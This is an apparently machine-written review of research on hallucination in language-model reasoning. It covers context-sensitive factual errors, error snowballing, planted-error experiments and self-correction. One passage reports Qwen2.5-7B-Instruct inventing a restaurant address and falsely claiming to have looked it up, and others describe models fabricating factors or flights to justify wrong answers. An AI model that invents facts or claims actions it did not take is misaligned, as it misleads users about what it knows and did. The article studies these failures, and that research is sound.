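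Jung and Gonen report that AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, which covers a wide range of unanswerable questions, found that fine-tuning for reasoning makes models worse at abstaining. That agrees with *The Reasoning Trap* but is harder to reconcile with GPT-OSS-20B's results on PhantomBench, where the same model invented less when it reasoned more. Both findings can hold if the training makes a model more inclined to answer, while extra thinking gives the trained model a better chance to notice that something is wrong. No study described here has tested that combination directly. A direct test would require training one model with and without reasoning, then running each version at several thinking budgets.

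Developers can evidently offset much of any increase in hallucination that reasoning training causes. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions that it does not get fully right, far below o4-mini's 99% on SimpleQA, even allowing for the different questions. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience but not an especially cautious one, since its rate is roughly 57%.

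## How a single reasoning step goes wrong

Two models can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. One never learned the fact it needed, while the other learned it but misstates it halfway through a long calculation. A model may also accept a false statement from the question, draw a conclusion that does not follow, report the contents of a source it never opened, or misread an image. The remedy depends on the cause, since a reference book helps a model that never learned what a drug contains but not one that adds a column of numbers incorrectly.

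### Facts the model never learned

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B could find medication problems in the health records of 277 patients in north-west England. The model had no reference works to consult, and it was repeatedly wrong about Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate. It implied in one case that Monomil XL contained clopidogrel, in another that it was a calcium channel blocker, and in a third that it was an opioid.

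Three different wrong answers suggest, but don't prove, that the model hadn't learned what Monomil XL contains. DeepSeek-V3 similarly gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. To confirm this explanation, someone would have to ask the model what Monomil XL contains, without giving it a patient record, and see whether it still answered incorrectly.

Sometimes the model recalled only part of the relevant fact. For 11 patients, it recalled that a clinical guideline set a threshold but used the wrong value.

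### Facts the model gets right when asked alone

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, ran that kind of check on mathematics problems. One of their examples starts from 284, adds up its proper divisors (those smaller than the number itself) and asks for the sum of the proper divisors of the result. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly gets 220 for the first sum. It then lists all eleven proper divisors of 220 without a mistake and writes that they add up to 304. The right total is 284. (Counting the 20 twice would give 304, though that is only a guess at what happened.)

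The paper calls errors like this "context-sensitive factual hallucinations", meaning that the model has the relevant knowledge but makes the error because of the surrounding reasoning. "Factual" here includes arithmetic, algebra and the use of theorems, so the 304 counts as a factual error as well as a miscalculation.

To find out how common these errors are, Hu and colleagues gave 2,500 problems to two related models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, labelled each trace as follows.

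1. The judge compares the final answer with the reference solution. If they match, it marks the trace correct and looks no further.
2. If the answer is wrong, the judge picks out the earliest sentence that throws off the rest.
3. It decides whether that sentence conflicts with the question or an earlier step (using 5 for a length that the question gives as 3) or is simply false (7 × 8 = 54).
4. For a false sentence, it writes a self-contained question that tests only that point. The small model answers this question with nothing else in view. A wrong answer means a knowledge gap, and a right one makes the original error context-sensitive.

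The judge's instructions include a sample in which a false sentence is rewritten as a question. The false sentence is that if a + b = 5 and ab = 6, then a² + b² = 11. The new question is what a² + b² equals given the same two equations, and the correct answer is 13.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct as percentages of all problems. The second row gives another judge's labels for the same traces. The third row shows the model after the training described below.

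| Model and judge | Correct | Conflict with context | Knowledge gap | Context-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, Qwen judge | 66.3 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 22.8 |
| Original model, GPT-OSS-120B judge | 64.4 | 10.2 | 4.4 | 21.0 |
| After step-level training | 72.2 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 16.9 |

Context-sensitive errors account for 68% of the wrong traces when Qwen is the judge and 59% when GPT-OSS-120B is. They are the largest category with both judges, but the judges may still have chosen different sentences or labels for the same trace. Qwen3-4B-Thinking had very few knowledge gaps but still made many context-sensitive errors.

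The figures count one error per wrong trace. They also leave out every false step in a trace that ended with the right answer.

More seriously, a right answer in isolation does not show that the context caused the error. Suppose a model gets each simple step right 99% of the time, whether inside a trace or alone, and its errors are independent. A trace of 100 such steps will contain at least one error about 63% of the time. If the model is then given the failed step on its own, it will get it right 99% of the time. The test would therefore attribute nearly all of these errors to context, although context had no effect. A more convincing test would be to sample the same step many times inside the trace and many times alone, then compare the error rates.

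The standalone question may also be easier, because it specifies exactly what to work out and the model can use several lines for a step that took one line in the trace.

Hu and colleagues have separate evidence that context can interfere. They had the large Qwen model add irrelevant statements from the same area of mathematics to existing problems, without changing the answers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% on GSM8K and from 78.0% to 71.2% on the harder MATH-500. Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost 13 and 6 points, respectively. But the large model was told to make the additions misleading, whereas a model's own earlier steps are mostly there because they help. The experiment therefore shows that interference happens but doesn't establish that it explains the 22.8%.

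The researchers then tried to train the model to avoid these errors. Their method adds a score for each step to the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, which scores whole responses by their final answers. The model generates eight responses to each problem. It then compares every step in a response with each of the other seven responses, and scores the comparison +1 if the other response supports the step, −1 if it contradicts the step and 0 if it does neither. The step's consistency score, r, is the sum of these values, each weighted by 0.8 if the other response reached the right final answer and by 0.2 if it didn't.

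This score adjusts how strongly training acts on the step. Let A be the ordinary score for the whole response, and let z be the number of standard deviations by which r lies above the average for that response. The step then receives

A × (1 + 0.05z) if A is positive, or A × (1 − 0.05z) if A is negative,

with the part in brackets kept between 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose four of the eight responses are right, so A is +1 for those four and −1 for the rest. One of the wrong responses contains the 304. The four right responses contradict it and the other three neither support nor contradict it, so r = 4 × 0.8 × (−1) = −3.2. If that is two standard deviations below the average for the response, the step receives −1.10, while an average step in the same response receives −1. Most of the training signal therefore still comes from the final answer.

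The method needs no outside source of facts, because a model that has learned a fact should get it right in most runs. But if every run makes the same mistake, the runs agree and the mistake looks correct. The model also makes errors when it checks its own steps. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with 76% of the contradictions that Qwen3-4B-Instruct flagged.

After training, context-sensitive errors fell by 5.9 points, correct answers rose by the same amount, and the other categories barely changed, as expected if the method works. But this comparison is with the untrained model, and ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics might have had much the same effect. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 57.8 before training, 64.3 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 66.0 with the step scores. The step scores therefore account for about a fifth of the improvement and add roughly 40%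 to the training time.

### False premises and invented support

Sometimes the error is already in the question, as with the invented terms in PhantomBench. GPT-OSS-20B's results there resemble the pattern in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*. The model usually answers correctly when asked only whether a term exists, but it often treats an invented term as real when asked something else about it, such as where it comes from. Researchers have run similar tests by planting false premises in technical questions.

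In tests by Yin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made up a restaurant address and falsely claimed to have looked it up. This is a clear case of invented support, because the claim gives the reader a reason to trust the address.

A model can also invent support for a true statement, and a grader who checks only whether the statement is true will miss it. Real references can also fail to support a claim. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports that even the most advanced models fell well short of substantiating their medical answers. Letting models retrieve documents helped but did not solve the problem. These findings concern references attached to answers, not to steps in a reasoning trace.

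### Invalid inferences and calculations

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

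A grader can detect errors by checking a competition solution against the known answer, but a new theorem has no answer key, and an invalid step can invalidate the proof even if the theorem is true. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small fraction, but it includes only errors found within a day. Since the manuscripts are finished papers, they don't show where in the model's reasoning the sign first went wrong, or whether the model would have got that step right on its own.

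In medicine, faulty reasoning appears to be a bigger problem than missing knowledge. Kim and colleagues report that physicians traced 64–72% of remaining hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning. In the first version of their study, seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise read models' responses to 20 case reports from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put each case's events in order, interpret the laboratory results and suggest diagnoses.

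Asking for a chronology gives a model many chances to make temporal errors, so the percentage might be lower for other medical questions. A physician may also see that a response puts an event in the wrong place, but can't tell from the response whether the model would have dated the event correctly if asked about it alone.

Normand and colleagues found an even more lopsided split. Of the 178 failures in their medication reviews, they classified 25 (14%) as factual and the other 86% as what they call contextual reasoning failures. For example, an 80-year-old woman with heart disease and documented frailty had stopped taking several heart medicines nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting every one.

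But 30 of these "reasoning" failures came from misunderstanding how British health care works. One patient was prescribed ramipril in both 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets because no single tablet provides the intended dose of 3.75 mg. The model treated the two prescriptions as an accidental duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet. Normand and colleagues trace such failures to a gap in the model's base knowledge. Counting all 30 as knowledge failures raises that category's share from 14% to 31%.

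Reasoning failures would still be the majority, at 69%. However, only one clinician judged the model's output, and the records contained no free-text notes, so some of the failures may be due to missing context.

### How annotators label faulty steps

Researchers classify reasoning errors in different ways. *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses an early scheme that separates mistakes in selecting evidence from mistakes in reasoning with it. It counts hallucination as a mistake in selecting evidence, and defines it as using evidence that contradicts the given context or cannot be verified from it.

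*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how models fail on familiar puzzles, had three people split each step into a premise and a conclusion. A wrong conclusion from a right premise is a "deductive failure", and a wrong conclusion from a wrong premise is a "compounded failure". A right conclusion from a flawed premise is "fortuitous correctness". *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) uses nine finer categories, including calculation, unit conversion, missing step and hallucination, for errors deliberately inserted into solutions to school mathematics problems.

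The table applies each scheme's definitions to two of the errors already described.

| Scheme | Adding the divisors of 220 to get 304 | Flagging a risk because Monomil XL is an opioid |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Factual error, then knowledge gap or context-sensitive after re-asking | Factual error, then knowledge gap or context-sensitive after re-asking |
| Xu and colleagues | Process mistake | Hallucination |
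| *PHANTOM RECALL* | Deductive failure | Compounded failure |
| *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* | Calculation | Hallucination |

Only the first scheme addresses what the model has learned, which takes an extra experiment to determine. The others describe the form of the error, which an annotator can identify by reading the text.

Medical studies differ even on how to classify a mistake in the order of events. Kim and colleagues count it as a reasoning failure. *Med-HEAL* labels temporal errors separately from reasoning failures, such as treating a suspected diagnosis as confirmed. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) uses a single hallucination label for invented facts and unsupported temporal and causal inferences. Under that label, even a true statement counts as a hallucination if the patient's record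 does not support it. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, checks separately whether a claim is correct and whether the supplied evidence supports it.

The amount of text that gets one label also varies. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduces DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 traces averaging 4,418 tokens, with problems from mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Human annotators marked whether each section of a trace is useful and whether it contains an error. For faulty sections, they also identified the first wrong step and gave an explanation and a correction. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) adds labels for individual sentences, including errors that the model later corrected. The paper says DeltaBench omits these corrected errors, and omitting them makes faulty steps look rarer than they are.

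*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude 4.5 to label every step. The share of steps marked as hallucinated ranges from 14% to 39% across its three sets of results. The labelling took into account whether the final answer was correct, and the researchers removed traces that seemed logically paradoxical, including any with a "severe logical epiphany". This presumably means a sudden jump from bad reasoning to a right answer. If so, the data leave out some of the cases where step labels are most needed.

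In *AgentHallu* (2026), ten annotators identified which step caused an AI agent's hallucination and assigned it to planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction or tool use. The imaginary restaurant lookup would fit under tool use.

Annotators can agree fairly well on how to classify errors. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), law students sorted errors in 480 model responses about Vietnamese law into nine types. Two students independently labelled each response as a whole, rather than step by step. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports 0.71 on a related measure for five kinds of mismatch between a written trace and the model's progress towards an answer. Confabulated steps were among the easiest for its annotators to identify.

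Agreement can look better when annotators see a proposed label first. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex labelled 3,207 incorrect turns by data-analysis agents. Some human annotators reviewed Codex's labels, while others chose labels without seeing them. Agreement was lower for the blind labels on a measure that gives rare and common categories equal weight. The study attributes this to cases near the boundary between categories.

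The physicians in the first version of the study by Kim and colleagues agreed much less. The average overlap between two physicians' choices of hallucination type was 0.27, on an index where 1 means identical choices. For example, in reviewing one timeline by OpenAI's GPT-4o, one physician objected that it left out the patient's gastric bypass operation, another that it ignored the timing of two earlier visits to the doctor, and a third that it put some findings at the wrong point in the history. The second physician labelled the error "condition unsupported" rather than "time unsupported", even though the objection was about timing. If physicians classified errors this inconsistently in the later audit too, the 64–72% is only a rough estimate.

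## How an early error spreads to later steps

Qwen3-4B-Base added up the divisors of 220 and incorrectly got 304. A later step might correct the total, or use it in an otherwise correct calculation and so pass the error on. The wrong total might also make the model more likely to write new false statements that fit it, which researchers call snowballing. Passing an error on is enough to make the final answer wrong, but only snowballing adds errors that the model would otherwise have avoided.

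### What the compounding argument leaves out

If each step of a trace has a 0.98 probability of being right, regardless of what happened before, the probability that all 50 steps are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes this argument to two 2023 sources, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and a paper by Dziri and colleagues. Some people have used the argument to predict a hard limit on what models that write token by token can do.

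Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, run the same arithmetic the other way. If each step is right with probability p, a model completes a task without error with probability s up to a length of

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

By this formula, a model has an even chance of completing a task of about 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A small gain in accuracy per step therefore lets the model complete a much longer task. Sinha and colleagues note that the formula assumes that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself.

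Dropping the second assumption changes the result a great deal. Suppose a chain that is right goes wrong with probability 0.02 at each step, as before, but a chain that is wrong recovers with probability 0.10. If w is the probability that the chain is wrong after a given step, then after the next step it is

w′ = 0.90 × w + 0.02 × (1 − w)

The share of wrong chains, w, levels off when as many chains recover as go wrong at each step, which happens at w = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10), or about 17%. After 50 steps, the chain is right about 83% of the time, compared with 36% in the simple version without recovery.

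The rates in both calculations are invented for illustration. In both, 64% of chains go wrong at some point in the 50 steps, but in the second, most of them recover. Recovery is one way a trace can contain an invalid step and still end correctly, as many in ProcessBench did. The share of chains that are wrong depends heavily on the repair rate. If that rate were 0.02 instead of 0.10, half the chains would be wrong in the long run.

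*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures how far an output has drifted from a reference text, and assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This approach suits tasks where the output has to match the reference, but works less well for reasoning traces, where a later correction can still lead to the right answer.

Assuming that every token carries the same independent risk of error can overestimate or underestimate how fast errors accumulate. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that errors cluster at a few key tokens, while grammar and context largely determine the rest. In a 1,000-token text, the chance of no error is about 0.004% if every token carries a 1% risk, but 82% if only 20 tokens carry that risk and the others carry none. By contrast, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors on repetitive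 tasks accumulate faster than independence predicts. Accuracy typically dropped sharply somewhere between 10 and 300 items, which is far less text than the models can take in.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for snowballing. Let q be the error rate when everything so far is right, and let c be the strength with which earlier errors raise the risk. The error rate at step t is then roughly

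q × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

With q = 0.02 and c = 0.05, the chance of an error rises from 2% at the first step to 22% at the fiftieth. These values are invented, and the paper does not fit the formula to data. An experiment would have to establish whether c is above zero.

### Committing to an answer before working it out

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, neither of which was a reasoning model, on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether two cities are connected by a list of 12 one-way flights. All the numbers are prime, none of the senators exist and none of the cities are connected, so a model that answers wrongly has to invent a factor, a senator or a flight to justify its answer.

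GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of its answers, so it gave its conclusion before any reasoning. Zhang and colleagues argue from complexity theory that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, cannot reliably solve such problems within a single token. If that first token is wrong, an explanation consistent with it has to support a wrong answer.

When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677. When the researchers asked GPT-4 separately about its own false claims, it recognised 87% of them, averaged over the three sets.

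One objection to the similar check by Hu and colleagues is that a rare slip will usually not recur on a second attempt. That objection is much weaker here because the error was common. GPT-4 called 374 of the 500 primes composite, and in 346 of those cases it rejected its own factors when asked afresh. Chance can't explain so large a difference. A general tendency to answer "no" might account for some of the 87%, since "no" was always the correct answer when the claim was false.

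Zhang and colleagues then added "Let's think step by step" to each question. The table pools GPT-4's results on all 1,500 questions.

| GPT-4 | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1,251 | 58 |
| Wrong answers with a snowballed claim | 1,086 | 55 |

When the model reasoned before answering, its error rate fell from 83% to 4%. About 95% of the remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, but the number of such answers also fell by about 95%. ChatGPT improved less. Its wrong answers fell from 902 to 141, and 123 of those 141 contained a snowballed claim.

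Writing the steps before the answer prevents most premature commitment, but a model can still make a false statement partway through its reasoning and then rely on it. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that three flights leave city E when there are only two. In the next step, it chose the flight that did not exist. When asked about that flight separately, it could tell that there was no such flight.

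These models are old, and the researchers chose the questions to provoke snowballing. The study shows that snowballing happens but gives little evidence of how common it is in ordinary use.

### How often one false claim follows another

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured snowballing in models' long, free-form factual answers. A Claude model with web search split each answer into claims and labelled each as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then compared the claims that follow a supported claim with those that follow an unsupported one.

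A model that knows nothing about an obscure topic will get one claim after another wrong, which could look as if the early errors caused the later ones. Chakrabarti therefore also analysed only the answers with both kinds of claim. The table gives these results for four sizes of Qwen3, in billions of parameters. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Unsupported, after a supported claim | Unsupported, after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
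|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

After a model makes one unsupported claim, its next claim is 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported, and the ratio rises with model size. Chakrabarti opens the abstract with "Bigger language models are less reliable" and concludes that mistakes compound faster in bigger models.

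The rising ratio is misleading on its own, because both error rates fall as the models grow. The ratio rises because the first rate falls faster, while the difference between the two rates hardly changes from 1.7B upwards. The smallest model's ratio could not have exceeded 1.35, because its first rate was already 74%. The ratio also did not rise steadily in a smaller test on 32 prompts without random sampling, where it peaked at 2.14 for the 4B model and was 1.66 for the 8B.

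Larger models also make fewer unsupported claims overall. On the same kind of prompt, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1% for the 0.6B model to 75.2% for a 32B model. On two other benchmarks, the 32B model did two and five points worse than the 14B model, though still far better than the smallest. Chakrabarti's other main measure is how much the rate of unsupported claims grows between the start and the end of an answer. The rate grows by 14% for the smallest model, from 63% to roughly 72%, and by 153% for the largest, from 11% to roughly 28%, which is still well below the smallest model's starting rate.

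It is still unclear whether the first false claim causes the second. Looking only at answers that mix true and false claims helps, but difficult facts can still cluster within an answer. For instance, a model might have learned where a minor politician was born but nothing about the politician's later career.

Chakrabarti offers more direct evidence by intervening after the first false claim. At risky points in the rest of the answer, Chakrabarti used a larger model's probabilities to adjust the smaller model's choice of next token. This cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%, so the later errors were not inevitable. Chakrabarti held the average disagreement between the two models constant so that the adjustment would not simply pull the smaller model towards the larger one. However, the larger model still identifies the doubtful tokens, and some of its knowledge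 may reach the smaller model that way.

None of these rates should be applied to reasoning traces, because the models ran with thinking turned off and Chakrabarti explicitly excludes reasoning chains from the paper's scope. Errors may well have different effects in the two kinds of text. A biography can continue to the end without contradicting a wrong date of birth, whereas a wrong number in a calculation may produce a contradiction a few lines later.

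Sinha and colleagues tested whether early errors cause later ones by editing the conversation history. In their deliberately simple task, the model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each of many common words. On every turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong.

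The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors they put in, the worse the model did on turn 100. Very large ordinary models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect on that turn after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the errors increased. For this task, c is above zero, and size alone doesn't remove the effect. The difficulty of each step probably matters as well. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter that only adds 1 stayed accurate where the running sum failed.

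With thinking turned on, the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is encouraging for long conversations, but it doesn't show what happens within a single reasoning trace. The experiment removed the thinking from earlier turns, and the models' new thinking did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also reduced the effect in ordinary models. The reasoning models may therefore have avoided the effect largely by ignoring the earlier errors, which is harder when the error is a few lines earlier in the same calculation.

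### Planting errors in a solution

Researchers study how an error spreads within a single trace by inserting one at a known place and letting the model continue. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) did this with 13 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model received a problem with the first part of a solution and had to finish it. The researchers compared accuracy after a correct beginning with accuracy after a damaged one, using 100 problems for each of five kinds of damage.

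| Damage | Example | Average loss of accuracy | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 9 × 4 = 15 | 18.0 points | 58 (Ministral 3B) |
| Changed units | minutes become seconds | 8.6 points | 33 (Ministral 3B) |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | "the problem author thinks 40 + 5 = 4" | 2.8 points | 17 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Missing steps | the solution jumps to "the answer is" | 2.2 points | 15 (Ministral 3B) |
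| Irrelevant additions | a character's favourite number | 0.4 points | 6 (Ministral 3B) |

Arithmetic errors hurt some models much more than others, which the average doesn't show. Five small models lost between 25 and 58 points, and the other eight lost at most 8. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 fell from 99% to 92%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one more problem right with the errors than without them. Aravindan and Kejriwal fit a curve showing that resistance to arithmetic errors grows with model size, but they had to guess the sizes of the commercial models, so the split between small and large models is more reliable than the slope of the curve.

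In one problem, a boy has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and then gives away half of the total. The damaged solution gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27. Its own arithmetic was right, so the error was passed on but did not snowball. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given a solution with 40 − 7 = 89, called the 89 a typo, recalculated and got the right answer.

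Occasionally the early error led to a new one. Ministral 8B reinterpreted a question about someone adding five squats a day, rather than using the false claim that 40 + 5 = 4, and answered 60 instead of the correct 45.

The unit results need some caution because many of the questions do not specify a unit. Some answers marked wrong may therefore be acceptable, since 9,600 seconds, for example, is the same as 160 minutes. The solutions were also short, at three to ten steps.

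von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, worked with much longer traces and found far less damage. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems. Each model first solved the problem correctly. The researchers then cut its trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, changed the text there and had the model continue eight times. They counted the model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

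Some of the seven changes were deliberately misleading, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. Others inserted random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and two were meant to be harmless. Robustness was close to perfect in most cases. It was lower when the change came early in the trace, and lowest for the smallest model, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Repeated errors had little effect on the stronger models. On the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five. A distilled 7B model's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 84.9%, and the 1.5B model's from 63.4% to 45.6%.

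Recovering from an inserted wrong step made the reasoning trace 9–32% longer for eight of the nine models. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much after almost any change, even when the inserted step was correct. The models often wrote something like "wait" soon after the inserted text and went back to the problem.

Paraphrasing the reasoning trace lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it introduced no deliberate error. An ordinary model reworded the trace so far and removed most of its expressions of doubt. The reasoning models then continued in the more confident style and got more answers wrong. A judge model found that 7% of the paraphrased mathematics traces were not equivalent to the originals, so changed content may explain a little of the drop in accuracy.

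### Why some errors spread and others do not

The two 2026 studies tested different models, but whether a model is a reasoning model can't fully explain how robust it is to errors. In *Fragile Thoughts*, which did not require a long reasoning trace, arithmetic errors did not hurt the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, and some reasoning models do very badly in other tests.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested distilled DeepSeek models from 7B to 70B, including several that von Recum and colleagues later found robust. They inserted text at the start of the model's thinking, such as a full derivation of a wrong answer or a solution to a different problem, and let the model continue. Accuracy dropped by as much as 92% of its original level. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a full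 wrong derivation helped, but accuracy recovered to at most about half its normal level.

One obvious difference between the tests is how much of the trace was damaged. von Recum and colleagues put one bad step into an otherwise correct trace that the model had written itself, so it still had plenty of sound work to go back to. In the test by Yang and colleagues, everything in the trace was wrong or irrelevant. A complete derivation also includes a final answer, so the model can finish by repeating it. GPT-4 was in a similar position after it had written "No" to the question about 9677.

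Factors other than the amount of wrong text also matter. Yang and colleagues also tried inserting only the first tenth of a derivation for an unrelated problem. Larger models did worse than smaller ones, with the smallest scoring 1.3 times as high as the largest. The larger models were more inclined to continue whatever the trace had started. Von Recum and colleagues also inserted the opening of an unrelated train of thought, but only after the model had done some work on the right problem, and the models usually returned to it.

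The problems also differed in difficulty. Von Recum and colleagues kept only those that all nine models could solve, including the one with 1.5 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues took their wrong derivations from a distilled model of the same size, so they could use only questions that model got wrong at least once in five attempts. Difficulty matters in other tests. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that a planted error spread to the answer in 7.5% of cases on high-school psychology questions and 53.7% on questions about global facts, although both sets were multiple-choice.

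Comparing the studies can't show how much each of these differences contributes, but one experiment isolates the effect of the continuing model's ability. Von Recum and colleagues damaged a trace 30% of the way through and handed it to a different model. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of problems when it continued the 1.5B model's traces, almost as often as on its own (99.3%). The 1.5B model was robust on 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's traces, only slightly more often than on its own (65.3%).

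Models may also resist planted errors more easily than their own. A planted error can look out of place because another model wrote it, or be obviously wrong, as in 40 − 7 = 89. A model's own error was plausible enough for it to generate, and whatever caused the error may also cause the model to miss it when rechecking.

*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined natural errors in 484 wrong answers to mathematics problems from four models. In 89% of them, the trace went wrong early and never recovered. The share was 92.9% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 80.2% for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. These figures don't show how often models recover from early errors, because the sample includes only wrong answers and traces that recovered would mostly have ended in right ones.

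*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that errors in a distilled 1.5B model often appear early and spread through steps that each make sense on their own. However, it marks a passage as invalid only if its error prevents the trace from reaching the right answer, which excludes any error that the model repaired. It also reports that the model could sometimes reach the right answer when restarted from the same point, so even these errors do not always make failure certain.

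## When self-checking repairs an error and when it reinforces it

After a reasoning model writes "wait" and goes back to an earlier line, repairing an error still requires it to notice that something is wrong, find the faulty step and replace it with a correct one. A model can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another.

### Noticing, finding and fixing

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, aimed to measure the three abilities separately. Li gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and collected their wrong solutions. Each model then judged whether its own solutions were correct. In separate tests, it tried to fix them without help, with a hint about where the error was, and over up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

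| Model | Wrong solutions | Judged wrong | Fixed, no hint | Fixed, with hint | Fixed within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% | 61% |

Noticing errors did not predict fixing them. Claude 3 Haiku judged only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions to be wrong, yet it fixed 43, so it had just approved at least 28 of the solutions it fixed. Li suggests that a model asked to check its work may simply solve the problem again and happen to get it right.

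Three models are too few to establish a general pattern, and Li gives only totals, which don't show whether a model was more likely to fix the errors it had detected. The detection test also contained only wrong solutions, so a model that labelled every solution wrong would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5's 82% could reflect an ability to tell wrong solutions from right ones, or a tendency to label solutions wrong.

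Li defines the middle task, finding the faulty step, but never scores it. The hints were the models' own guesses about where the error was, so a wrong guess could send the model to a correct step. According to the abstract, hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat fixed eight errors with them and five without. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) instead concerns hints that give the error's true location. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models locate their errors better when they write their reasoning as separate, clearly bounded thoughts. The model can then restart from the last correct thought, which improved results by 15–31% when a perfect outside checker told the model whether its answer was right.

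Li also proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which resist correction. The evidence is that DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate model, fixed the smallest share of its errors, 5 out of 30. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models.

### Reviewing an answer without outside help

All of Li's correction tests start from a wrong solution. In ordinary use a model does not know whether its answer is wrong, and a review can spoil a right one. If a model's accuracy is a, and its review repairs a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones, accuracy changes by

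(1 − a) × r − a × b

If a model is 95% accurate before self-checking, it has to correct wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones to keep its accuracy from falling.

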